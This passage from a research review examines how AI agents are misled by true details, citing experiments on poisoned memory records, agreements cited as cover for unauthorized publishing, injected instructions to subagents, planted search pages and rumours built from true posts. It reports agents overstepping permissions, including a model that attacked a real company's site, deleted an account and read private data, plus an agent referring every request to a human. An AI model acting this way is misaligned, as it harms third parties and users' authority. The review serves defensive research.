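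The agents also had some reason to rely on the memory record, because they were instructed to decide according to the user's clearance and had no other information about it. When Kwon added a reliable staff directory and told the agent to check it, the three models tested made no wrongful grants and still approved legitimate requests. Labelling the record "unverified" was much less effective, and telling the agent to distrust it made the agent refer every request to a human, even when the record was right.

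Memory could also make the mistake in the developer quiz more harmful. Abbas and Xu warn that an agent might save its "Verified" verdict and that a later step might treat it as established fact. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, but Kwon's results suggest that a flat record of the verdict would be persuasive. Abbas and Xu propose storing every role with its issuer, the strength of the evidence and an expiry date, in fields that the model cannot create or upgrade. The issuer field would show that a developer's status was based on a quiz, and the expiry date would at least limit how long Alice's old promotion could cause harm.

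## Can a real identity or a real agreement be stretched into permission?

An agent can exceed its permissions even when the sender's identity or the agreement the sender cites is real. In the clearest experiment, citing a real but limited agreement more than doubled how often an agent requested actions its user had not approved. However, the experiment used one small model, and some of its other results complicate that finding.

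### An agreement to draft as a reason to publish

Boots simulated a workplace in which AI agents prepare briefs for a user. One brief covers a fictional event, including its date, location and capacity, and the other covers a fictional resource. A coordinator agent asks other agents to research, check and publish the brief, and a sender agent gives the coordinator misleading messages. Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, played every role. Boots ran 1,260 episodes across four experiments.

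In the experiment on agreements, the coordinator first agreed to prepare a brief with citations and to obtain a separate review of the evidence. The sender later proposed releasing the brief outside the organization and falsely said the release was approved. The coordinator could see the user's permission record, which did not allow the release. Boots varied one clause of the sender's message, so that the sender either invited the coordinator to review the proposal on its merits or cited the earlier agreement as a reason to go ahead.

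The agreement is the anchor detail, because the coordinator really made it and it was still in the conversation. The target claim is that the agreement covers publication.

Citing the agreement raised the number of episodes with an unauthorized request from 26 of 60 (43.3%) to 58 of 60 (96.7%). In 32 of the 60 matched pairs, the coordinator made an unauthorized request only when the sender cited the agreement, and no pair showed the reverse. The coordinator got the facts in the brief right in both versions. Separate software blocked every unauthorized request, so these figures are counts of attempts.

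Two further conditions make the result harder to interpret.

| Earlier exchange with the sender | Unauthorized requests | Required research and checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Acknowledgment only | 4 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Agreement, not cited later | 26 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Agreement, cited later | 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The coordinator always overstepped when there was no earlier exchange, so the 43.3% may be the figure that needs explaining. The agreement committed the coordinator to careful checking, which may have made it more cautious until the sender used the same agreement to argue for release. Boots notes that this comparison can't isolate the effect of the agreement, because the conversations before the request differed. The low figure for a bare acknowledgment isn't reassuring, because in that condition the coordinator never commissioned the required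 work and marked claims as verified without support in 38 of 60 episodes.

Some of the increase could come from removing the invitation to judge the proposal on its merits, which the appeal to the agreement replaced. Boots also did not test what happens when the sender cites an agreement that the coordinator never made, so the experiment shows that citing an agreement strongly affected this model, but not that the agreement had to be real.

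### Why the null result for authority says little

Boots also tested whether claiming an official role helped the sender, and found no difference in either of two tests. In the first, the sender asked the coordinator to mark a figure as verified although the necessary record was missing. The coordinator never did, whether or not the sender claimed to be in charge of verification. In the second, the coordinator requested an action that the user had not approved. It did so in all 60 episodes with the claim and all 60 without it.

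The second test can't show whether authority matters, because the rate was already at its maximum. The first test is more informative, since the rate could have risen from zero and did not. But even 60 independent trials without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, and these trials were all variations on two tasks. A claimed role might also change an agent's decision only when that decision is close, and this one evidently was not.

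Authority does seem to matter in some other tests. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models went along with an incorrect majority of their peers. Attaching a safety credential to that majority raised the rate from 13.3% to 23.5%. But *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no consistent effect of authority across eight models. A casual remark from a few people worked about as well as an executive order, though conformity was between 80% and 88% at every level of authority, which left little room for authority to raise it.

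### Evidence from other models

A much larger experiment found effects for both authority and commitment. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on. They asked the models for help making six regulated substances, and compared seven persuasion techniques with control prompts. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, technique and prompt type, or 126,000 in total.

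| Technique | Compliance with control prompt | Compliance with persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| All seven combined | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Each single-technique row pools 18,000 conversations, so chance can't plausibly explain the gaps. All seven techniques raised compliance on all three models, although two of the 21 increases were not statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues caution against ranking the techniques, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the technique.

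The commitment result resembles Boots's, but the experiments tested different things. Meincke and colleagues had the model answer an easier, related question before the objectionable one. Answering the easier question might have made the model more willing to continue, or it might only have made the next question look ordinary in context. Boots kept the earlier agreement the same in both versions and changed only whether the sender cited it. The harm also differed, since Meincke and colleagues tested whether a model would break its own safety rules, while Boots tested whether it would exceed a user's permission.

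The best evidence that other models exceed their permissions comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). It tested four models on 286 tasks, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools). The agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Ordinary task pressures caused more overstepping than malicious injections did.

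More reasoning did not consistently reduce the problem in that study, so switching on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, which Boots had switched off, would not necessarily have helped. Still, the 96.7% rate comes from one small model in two invented tasks. It is a poor guide to how often a more capable agent would overstep, though the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over.

### True information about where a report came from

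In a separate experiment with 80 matched sets of episodes, Boots tested whether more information about a message's source would help agents avoid confusing identity, evidence and permission. In every version, the software confirmed the sender's identity and showed the coordinator the user's actual permissions. One version added information tracing each claim to its origin. Another added instructions to check the evidence and the scope of the permission, along with trusted results showing which claims had support.

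| Information given to the coordinator | Unauthorized requests under attack | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's confirmed identity | 38 of 80 (47.5%) | 80 of 80 |
| Provenance added | 61 of 80 (76.3%) | 80 of 80 |
| Evidence and scope checks added | 12 of 80 (15.0%) | 80 of 80 |

Provenance made the coordinator considerably more likely to overstep, but Boots did not establish why. A full history might make a report look more finished, and so ready to publish. The extra text might also have distracted a small model from the permission record. Either way, the history of a claim about an event's capacity doesn't show whether the user wants the brief released.

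The checks worked much better without making the coordinator refuse everything. Half of the honest tasks required an action that the user had approved, and the coordinator completed all of those tasks. The instructions to check scope probably accounted for most of the improvement, because every violation in this experiment concerned permission rather than unsupported evidence. However, Boots did not test the instructions separately from the trusted results. The remaining failure rate was 27.5% for event briefs and 2.5% for resource briefs.

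*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker sign of the same problem in orchestrators, which are agents that assign tasks to other agents, called subagents. Each orchestrator could choose among four subagents, one of which had a harmful or careless goal. In most tasks, the orchestrator saw a label for each subagent with information such as which model it ran on or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family.

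These labels appear to influence which subagent gets the work. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The labels may not explain the whole gap, since the models behind them also changed in the examples that Mao and colleagues describe in detail.

Proving that a subagent's label is genuine does not establish that its advice is safe, because the subagent can still have read a poisoned web page. When Mao and colleagues added such proof for the model Minimax-M3, its harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1 out of 100 in one harness and from 20.6 to 23.4 in another, and barely changed in a third. They argue that the proof made the risky subagent's label more credible. But hiding the labels also raised the harm score slightly in two of the three harnesses, and the results have no margins of error, so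 the smaller changes may be noise.

### Correct notes and a changed phone number

Good work can hide a harmful action in the same way. In one of Mao and colleagues' cases, a user asked an agent system to summarize the AI chip market from a local web page and save the summary in a notes file. The page also contained a planted instruction to change a phone number in the user's contacts file. The orchestrator and all four subagents ran on GLM-4.7.

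All four subagents read the page, and one warned that the instruction about the phone number was an injection. Another had already changed the number. The orchestrator then asked the subagent that had changed it to write the notes, which it did correctly, and the orchestrator reported the task as complete. Nobody checked the contacts file, so the wrong number stayed there.

The notes were true, relevant to the user's request and easy to check. They were good evidence that the subagent could summarize a page, but almost no evidence about what else it had changed. To find the problem, the orchestrator needed to compare the contacts file with its earlier state, and the warning gave it reason to do so.

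Mao and colleagues chose this single run as an illustration. They give no matching run with bad notes, so it can't show that the quality of the notes caused the orchestrator to overlook the edit. Warnings did often fail in the wider results. When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still adopted or acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases, on average across 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness. A language model scored the runs and agreed with human experts on 92.7% of a sample of 96. In many other tasks, no contradicting evidence arrived.

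### A real company with almost the right name

In the most serious case, no one was trying to deceive the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

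The model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found the website of a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted a user's account, and stopped only after it lost access. This was the most aggressive of four runs of the exercise, and in all four the model mistook the same real company for the target.

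The model identified the website as real but still treated it as part of the exercise, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. The second reason had some merit, since a model with no internet access should be able to reach only what the organizers had provided. But a matching name did not mean the company had consented to an attack. When Anthropic re-ran key moments of the incident, the model's reasoning questioned ownership or authorization only 1.5% of the time.

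Anthropic also edited the record of the incident to see what would change the model's behaviour.

| Evidence added before the re-run | Share of re-runs that engaged the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a business several years old | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference because the model had already accepted that, but evidence about permission made a large difference. With the notice on the system, nearly all the remaining activity was reading rather than changing data or trying to bypass security. None of these edits changed the company's name, so they don't show how much the resemblance contributed to the mistake.

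Newer models do better at this point in the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the moment of discovery, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed about 82% of the time, compared with about 17% for Opus 4.7. Each replay covered only one step, and Mythos 5.1 was continuing from another model's actions.

Anthropic also interrupted the record at various points to question Opus 4.7. When asked what the system was, the model gave a 25% probability, on average, that the system belonged to a real company unrelated to the exercise. That chance of attacking an outsider was too high to ignore, yet when asked whether it was authorized to access the system, the model said yes 75% of the time.

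Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system. The model conceded every time that it did not. The second question was leading, and Anthropic found that phrasing influenced such answers, but answering it also required a fact not contained in the company's name. Opus 4.7 had relied on the company's real name to decide what it was allowed to attack, much as Boots's coordinator decided what it could publish based on what it had actually agreed to draft.

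## Can true statements lead an agent to a false conclusion?

They can. In the largest experiment on this question, most models accepted rumours that went beyond the true posts they had read. Studies of misleading evidence also cover two situations in which part of what the agent reads is false, and each calls for a different check. Suppose an agent has to find out whether an airport has closed, and the airport is in fact open. (The example comes partly from *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026).)

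| Situation | What the agent reads | What would expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement is true | Posts about late flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers | Noticing that no post mentions a closure |
| A false claim sits beside true ones | The same posts, plus a false one about a closure | Checking the claim about the closure |
| The text cites a real institution for something it never said | A post about a closure notice from the national aviation authority | Looking for the notice on the authority's own website |

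When every statement is true, an agent can check them all and find nothing wrong. This is paltering with an agent as the target.

### Rumours suggested by true posts

Hu and colleagues used tweets about six news events from 2014 and 2015, including the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings plane crash. Journalists had labelled the tweets for an earlier study. The 4,950 tweets labelled as true or as not rumours were the source material, and 1,090 rumours about the same events were the targets. GPT-4.1-mini selected from the source tweets, turned its selections into short posts and arranged them to suggest a target rumour without presenting it as fact. It also checked the posts against the original tweets.

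An agent read the posts and reported its conclusion before seeing the rumour. The researchers then showed the agent the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it. They ran this test five times for each rumour. Twelve of the 14 models accepted rumours more than 65% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest rate, at 91.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, at 42.4%.

The posts clearly made the difference. In a separate test with 158 of the rumours, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 0.4% when it had to judge from the evidence without any posts, and 57.2% when it had the arranged posts. Familiar names had almost no effect. When the researchers replaced the real names in the same posts with fictional ones, Qwen2.5-7B's rate stayed at 57.2%, and the rates for two other models each fell by 1.2 points.

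The main results probably rest on far fewer than 1,090 rumours. For example, the dataset lists 126 rumours about Vladimir Putin's absence from public view in 2015, but most models' acceptance rates for that event are exact multiples of 1/30, as they would be if each model had judged six rumours five times. The same arithmetic for all six events gives a total of 158 rumours, which is also the size of the deduplicated set that Hu and colleagues used in other tests. That is enough to show that the problem is common, but not to be sure that exactly twelve models exceed 65%, since GPT-4.1 scored 65.9% and Qwen2.5-7B 67.1%.

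True material was much less persuasive without careful arrangement. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure achieved 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% when a single prompt was used for all the selecting and writing. The full procedure also used more model calls and different prompts, so the gap can't be attributed to the order of the posts alone. Adding more true posts didn't always increase acceptance, which in one comparison peaked at 11 to 15 posts and then fell.

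*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the team's earlier paper with the same acceptance data, concluded that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. The evidence is mixed. In two comparisons, models trained to reason accepted more rumours than ordinary models of the same size, by 12 and 5 points. But GPT-4.1 accepted fewer than its two smaller versions, and each newer Claude Haiku accepted fewer than the one before. All 14 models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may well do better.

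Unlike a real platform, the simulation also had no ranking algorithm and no other users posting corrections, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Thirteen people in a Sydney café

In December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in Sydney. The rumour was that 13 hostages were inside. In Hu and colleagues' example, the agent read six posts describing police around the café, people visible through the windows, and a count of 13 people. The agent accepted the rumour and explained that "Multiple sources indicate 13 hostages". Its stated confidence of 0.88 referred to the initial conclusion it reached before seeing the rumour.

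The agent had assumed that everyone counted was a hostage and that the count included every hostage. The posts established neither. If somebody had counted hostages through a window, 13 would be a minimum, since others could have been out of sight. If the count included staff who had escaped or people outside, it might be of little use for estimating the number of hostages.

Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), who collected the original tweets, record in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* that the gunman held ten customers and eight employees. Thirteen was therefore too low at the start, though it could have been right later if some of the 18 had got out.

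Some of the other examples required less guesswork. One rumour about the 2014 Ottawa shooting was that the suspect had converted to Islam, and the posts already mentioned reports of a conversion. An agent that accepted this rumour was mostly trusting an unconfirmed report rather than inventing a connection. By contrast, posts about the Charlie Hebdo attack placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. The agent concluded that he was the first victim, but the posts did not give the order of the deaths.

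### A rumour can be true

Zubiaga and colleagues define a rumour as unverified information that may turn out to be true, partly false or entirely false. Their journalists labelled each rumour as true, false or still unverified once the event was over. Hu and colleagues combined the false and unverified rumours, so some that agents accepted may have been true.

An agent can be wrong to accept a rumour even if the rumour is true, because the posts it relied on may not establish it. The acceptance rates therefore measure how often agents went beyond the evidence, not how often they believed something false. The rates may also exaggerate the problem, because the agents could answer only "true" or "false". When Hu and colleagues later added both an "uncertain" option and warnings from a program called the Grounded Monitor, four models made better decisions.

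Twitter users had a similar weakness during the same events. Zubiaga and colleagues found that they tended to support unverified rumours, whether or not the rumours later proved true.

### Five agents with the same posts

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a group would correct individual mistakes. In one version, five runs of the same model voted on each rumour. Across four model families, the majority accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumours. In the Sydney example, a bare majority of three runs accepted the claim that there were 13 hostages.

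Voting helps when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If five agents independently accepted a rumour 70% of the time, a majority would accept it 84% of the time, so voting would make matters worse. The actual acceptance rates under voting were close to those of individual agents, which suggests that the five runs tended to agree about each rumour. They had read the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence beyond the posts.

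In another version, a separate judge read the original posts and all five agents' reports, and accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of rumours. This was a weak test of review because the judge was DeepSeek-R1-14B, which had accepted 76.8% of the rumours when it read the posts itself. A better model might have caught more mistakes.

### How much a single post moves an agent

To find out which posts mattered, Hu and colleagues measured what they call *belief pull*. They asked a model about a rumour with no posts, then with one post, and compared the probabilities it gave to the answer "true":

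belief pull = ln(odds with the post) − ln(odds without it)

Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 10% without any posts and 50% after reading one. Its odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so the belief pull is ln 9, or about 2.2. The model has responded as if the post had a likelihood ratio of 9. Belief pull does not show what the ratio should have been, so a large pull could mean that the post was strong evidence or that the model gave it too much weight.

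The measure identified posts that affected the final answer. In each of 223 sets of misleading posts, Hu and colleagues deleted the one with the strongest pull. Averaged over six models, this changed the answer from "true" to "false" in 15.5% of sets, compared with 4.8% when they deleted another post at random. Compared with a random deletion, deleting the strongest post reduced the odds of a "true" answer by about 8% in the least affected model and by a factor of more than 2,000 in the most affected.

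Adding an influential post to ordinary reports about the same event had almost no effect on average. Hu and colleagues conclude that its influence depended on the posts around it. A simpler explanation may be that most of the influential posts were tested on claims unrelated to them, since they came from sets about 37 rumours and the ordinary reports covered 251 claims.

The researchers then used invented worlds in which they could prove what the evidence supported. For instance, if one post places event A before event B and another places B before C, then A must have come before C. Three models accepted claims supported this way 96% to 100% of the time.

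Hu and colleagues tested whether misleading stories leave a recognizable pattern in the pulls of their individual posts. They measured how much the pulls varied within each set and chose a cut-off that only 10% of sets made from short, randomly chosen statements would exceed. Depending on the model, 73% to 100% of the misleading stories exceeded it, but so did 81% to 100% of the properly supported ones, so a detector based on this pattern would have flagged most of the sound stories too.

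A post's influence on an agent may not match the strength of its evidence, but a large change in the agent's belief is not enough to show overweighting. If the post contains decisive evidence, it should affect the agent's belief strongly, and deleting it should change the answer.

### A false recommendation among true facts

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a test called SearchGEO around 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each request, the researchers replaced the top one or top three real results of the agent's first search with pages promoting a made-up product or service. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer recommended that product or service.

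GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages. It was told to keep background facts, such as regulations and basic statistics, correct and to lie only about what the attacker was promoting. The institutions on the pages were fictional, so this tests false claims placed beside true ones, without the credibility of a real institution's name.

| Planted material | Average success, 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
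|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Hidden statement presented as fact | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Claim only in the search summary | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0% |
| One forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Three sources that seem to agree | 24.8% | 72.7% | 2.3% |
| An authority and two sources that cite it | 37.2% | 65.9% | 2.3% |
| All attacks | 13.4% | 31.4% | 0.8% |

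None of the 264 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded, which gave it the lowest overall success rate. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest. In 572 runs without planted pages, no model recommended any of the promoted products or services, so the planted pages must have caused the recommendations. The rates apply only if the attacker has already got a page to the top of the search results, which may be difficult in practice.

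False evidence worked more often than instructions on Gemini 3 Flash. A hidden instruction succeeded in 1 of 44 cases, while a factual-sounding statement hidden in the same places succeeded in 8. A model that has learned to ignore commands in web pages may still believe false claims made there.

The most resistant models seem to have avoided the lies in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and relied on the other pages, though in a side test it also rejected legitimate software. GPT-5.4-mini usually searched only once, and Chen and colleagues suggest it relied more on what it already knew. More searching did not guarantee a better answer, since 9.1% of attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded even though it averaged almost five searches per request.

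When an authority and two sources citing it failed to produce a recommendation, the model's answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15% of cases, compared with its answer without planted pages.

Chen and colleagues did not test the same false claims without the true background facts. Those facts may have made the pages more convincing, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

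Agents may do much worse when they have only the misleading document. Schlichtkrull asked 19 models whether to include such a document in a summary for a user. Without any protection, the models included between 61.7% and 98.3% of 60 documents. These rates are not directly comparable with SearchGEO's, because the standard for including a document in a summary is lower than for recommending a product, and most of the models were older.

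### Sources that only seem independent

In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted sources. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two different sources that seemed to agree, and 77% with three. Neither repeating the same forged authority up to three times nor moving the planted pages further down the results made much difference.

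An agent is right to ignore repetition and to give weight to several independent sources. Three pages by one writer deserve little more weight than one page, just as the extra details in the thief's email add little evidence beyond the invoice number. Gemini 3 Flash apparently took different websites and writing styles as signs of independence, but an attacker can easily fake both.

The citation chain is better evidence of a mistake because its pages visibly depend on one another. A review cites the supposed authority, and a forum post cites both. If the review and the post merely repeat the authority's claims, they should add little, but average success was 37.2% with them and 14.2% with an authority alone. The chain also displaced three honest results instead of one, though that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since three copies of one forged authority did no better than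 a single copy on Gemini 3 Flash. But the pages in the chain also had different text, and the review may have looked like a separate assessment of the product.

### Real institutions and invented statements

A writer can make an invented claim more credible by attributing it to a real institution without the institution's knowledge. For example, an article might say that the US Federal Reserve issued a warning about mortgages when it did not. An agent that looks up the Federal Reserve will find that it exists, but its existence is almost no evidence that it issued the warning, because anybody can use its name.

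In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that language models often write false articles this way. They made 5,880 attempts to get seven models to produce misinformation, using seven methods and 60 topics. Some attempts gave the model only a topic, while others had it rewrite a genuine article to make it misleading.

In the articles written from a topic alone, between 52% and about 90% of the institutions were real, depending on the model, but only 5% to 36% of the people and 2% to 6% of the contact details were. Many of the invented phone numbers had a Washington area code. An agent that checked only the institutions would often find that they were real, even though the expert and the press office's phone number were more likely to be false.

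Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how credible each article's sources appeared. Ratings tended to be higher when more of the names were real, but they were largely unrelated to whether the article's claims were supported. An agent that relied on such an impression would be responding to real names, which are weak evidence that the story is true.

The rewritten articles mostly placed false claims beside true ones. With one method, a fact-checking agent found support for 82.7% of the claims, only 13.6 percentage points less than in the original articles. An agent that checked a single claim at random would usually find it correct and could miss a changed one.

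An average article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check in full, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 (which Huang and colleagues round down to 3) for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose articles cost about a tenth of a cent each to generate. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the cost of checking. These figures are partly estimates and exclude the cost of asking an expert when public sources were not enough.

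VEX-Bench measures how credible false articles look and how hard they are to check, not how often an agent would believe them. Its measure of difficulty also covers a whole article. An agent that only needs to know whether the Federal Reserve issued a warning could start with the Federal Reserve's announcements, which should take much less work than checking every claim in the story.

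## Do language models give a true detail more weight than it deserves?

Language models probably do give a true detail too much weight in some situations, but the evidence is indirect. Studies of how models weigh evidence have found that they both overreact and underreact to it. None measured how much a confirmed detail in a deceptive message raises a model's belief in the accompanying claim.

### A measure of overweighting

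One way to measure the weight an agent gives a detail is to compare how far its belief moved with how far it should have moved:

weight = change in log-odds ÷ ln(likelihood ratio)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so the numerator of the fraction is what Hu and colleagues call belief pull. A weight of 1 is correct, and a weight above 1 is too high.

Suppose an agent gives an email a 20% chance of being genuine, confirms a detail with a likelihood ratio of 3, and raises that chance to 60%. The odds have risen from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of 6, so the agent gave the detail a weight of ln 6 ÷ ln 3, or about 1.6. A weight of 1 would have raised the chance to 43%.

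The measure is unstable for weak details, which matter most here. The supplier's registered name in the earlier example had a ratio of 1.1, so it should have raised belief from 5% to 5.5%. An agent that went to 6% would have a weight of 2, although the extra half a percentage point hardly matters. If the ratio is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. For weak details, subtracting the two quantities is better than dividing them.

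### The name experiment as a Bayesian would read it

In AgentDojo, using the user's correct name raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 45.8% to 46.1%, while using a wrong name cut it to 23.2%. If we treat these rates as the model's degree of belief that the message came from the user, GPT-4o responded as if a right name had a likelihood ratio of 1.01 and a wrong name 0.36. A Bayesian would update the same way if they thought that 99.3% of genuine users and 98.0% of impostors get the name right.

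The pattern Debenedetti and colleagues found fits a good reasoner who considers names easy to obtain. It does not by itself show that models overweight a correct name, and they could even be underweighting it. If only half of impostors knew the name, a correct name would have a likelihood ratio of about 2 and should have raised belief to about 63%.

However, a success rate doesn't measure how confident the model was in each case. A rate of 46% could mean that the model was 46% confident every time, or that it was certain in 46% of cases and unconvinced in the rest.

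### Acting on a claim without believing it

*BASIL* (2025) defines a model's belief as the probability it gives when asked. That can differ a great deal from what the model does.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and gave it tasks that depended on them. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned that the prompt was the source. The researchers also translated the model's internal activity into words, and found terms such as "false" and "wrong" much more often than when the prompt contained no fact. The model seems to have been following the prompt without accepting what it said. (For these internal readings, the researchers used text written by a retrained version of the model, but readings taken from the prompt alone gave similar results.)

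A model can also adopt an answer that it would reject if asked to check it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve open-weight models logic puzzles along with proposed solutions that broke the rules. Eleven of the models rejected at least 90% of these solutions when asked only to check them and allowed to show their working. When asked to solve the puzzles with the same solutions on offer, the models adopted them 93% to 100% of the time, even if they had rejected them as checkers, and Qwen3-32B adopted every bad solution despite having rejected them all.

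An agent may pay a thief even if it has little confidence in the new account. To measure overweighting, a researcher needs to record both what the agent does and what probability it assigns to the claim.

### How closely models follow Bayes' rule

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, came closest to using the measure above. They tested, for example, how a stated preference for "social observers" changed the odds a model gave to Jane Austen over Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author. They plotted each change in log-odds against the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1, but the ten models in their main comparison underreacted to the evidence, with slopes between 0.30 and 0.48. These models had at most 15 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, so current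 agents may behave differently.

The likelihood ratios in that study came from the models themselves, so it tested their consistency. A model that wrongly assumed no thief could know an invoice number would still pass if it updated accordingly. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) shows how easy such a test can be to pass. GPT-4o and Claude reported beliefs close to those implied by their own inputs, but in one part of the study, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model considered the evidence impossible if the hypothesis was false. Recipients of the extortion emails may have treated a leaked password similarly.

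Models do much better when they are given the correct probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented classes of proteins, told models the probability of each experimental result for each class, and asked them to update their beliefs after every experiment. The models were far off without reasoning, but modern models came very close to the exact answer with reasoning switched on.

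An agent has to estimate how many impostors know the invoice number, because that information isn't in the email. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that asking a model directly for the logarithm of a likelihood ratio produced inflated figures that often had the wrong sign. Estimating the ratio is probably harder for a modern agent than applying it.

The weight a model gives to evidence also depends on the form of that evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, then added new tosses to see how firmly each model held its estimate. The original 64 tosses should have carried the same weight as 64 new ones. Depending on the model, they carried the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses when shown as a list and 9 to 151 when shown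 as a count. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the range was 58 to 67 for both forms.

An agent might likewise weigh a ledger entry differently from its own note that the "invoice matches", although coin tosses are very different from invoices.

### Sources with a track record

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Itai Shapira, Myra Cheng and Hadas Orgad tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They added a claim that one of the wrong answers was right. The models chose that answer more often when the prompt gave the claim's source a better record of past accuracy.

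That is the right direction, but it's hard to tell whether the models moved too far. On a question with four options, suppose a source is right 80% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. The source is then 12 times as likely to give an answer when that answer is right as when any one other option is right (80% ÷ 6.7%). A model that gives its own answer a 90% probability and the source's answer 5% should therefore keep its own, but a model that gives them 80% and 10% should switch. The ratio is lower if the source's answer is a common mistake, and the researchers picked wrong answers that another model found plausible. They did not try to work out how far each model should have moved.

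Some of the extra trust rested on unverified claims. Most models followed a wrong answer nearly as often when a user merely reported that a lookup tool had returned it as when the tool itself returned it. Similarly, Kawada and Kellis found that all nine models they tested accepted a wrong arithmetic answer more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is". Although a calculator is usually more reliable than a guess, a user can claim to have used one without having done so.

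A model can be hard to persuade and still weigh evidence badly. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's broader comparison, half of the claims were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice.

Models discount hearsay. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models new information either as something they had learned or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 test configurations, the hearsay version moved their probabilities 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less. Jhang had no benchmark for the correct discount, so we can't tell from the study whether the models discounted hearsay enough.

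Some evidence also suggests that models don't extend trust from a good record to every subject. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), after a speaker had made accurate predictions, five of six models gave more weight to the speaker's claims about other natural causes, but not to claims about spirits. However, an invoice and a bank account are much more alike than river levels and spirits, so a model might still trust a statement about a bank account because a statement about an invoice was correct.

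### A wrong answer with the right last digit

The most direct test of whether passing an easy check helps a false claim comes from arithmetic. Kawada and Kellis give the example 4 × 28 + 15 = 127. If a calculator reports 138, a model can reject it by working out only the last digit. If it reports 137, the last digit is correct, so the model has to do the whole calculation to find the mistake. The last digit is a kind of anchor detail, because it is true and easy to check but doesn't establish the rest of the answer.

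All nine models accepted wrong answers more readily when the last digit was right. To rule out the possibility that models more readily accept any answer that is off by a round number, the researchers compared these problems with exact division, where the last digit is not easy to work out. The effect was stronger when the last digit was easy to check.

Part of the effect arose because the models already gave a higher probability to wrong answers with the right last digit. After the researchers matched answers on this probability, the effect was still clear in two Gemma models and Qwen3-14B, but small or absent in the Llama models.

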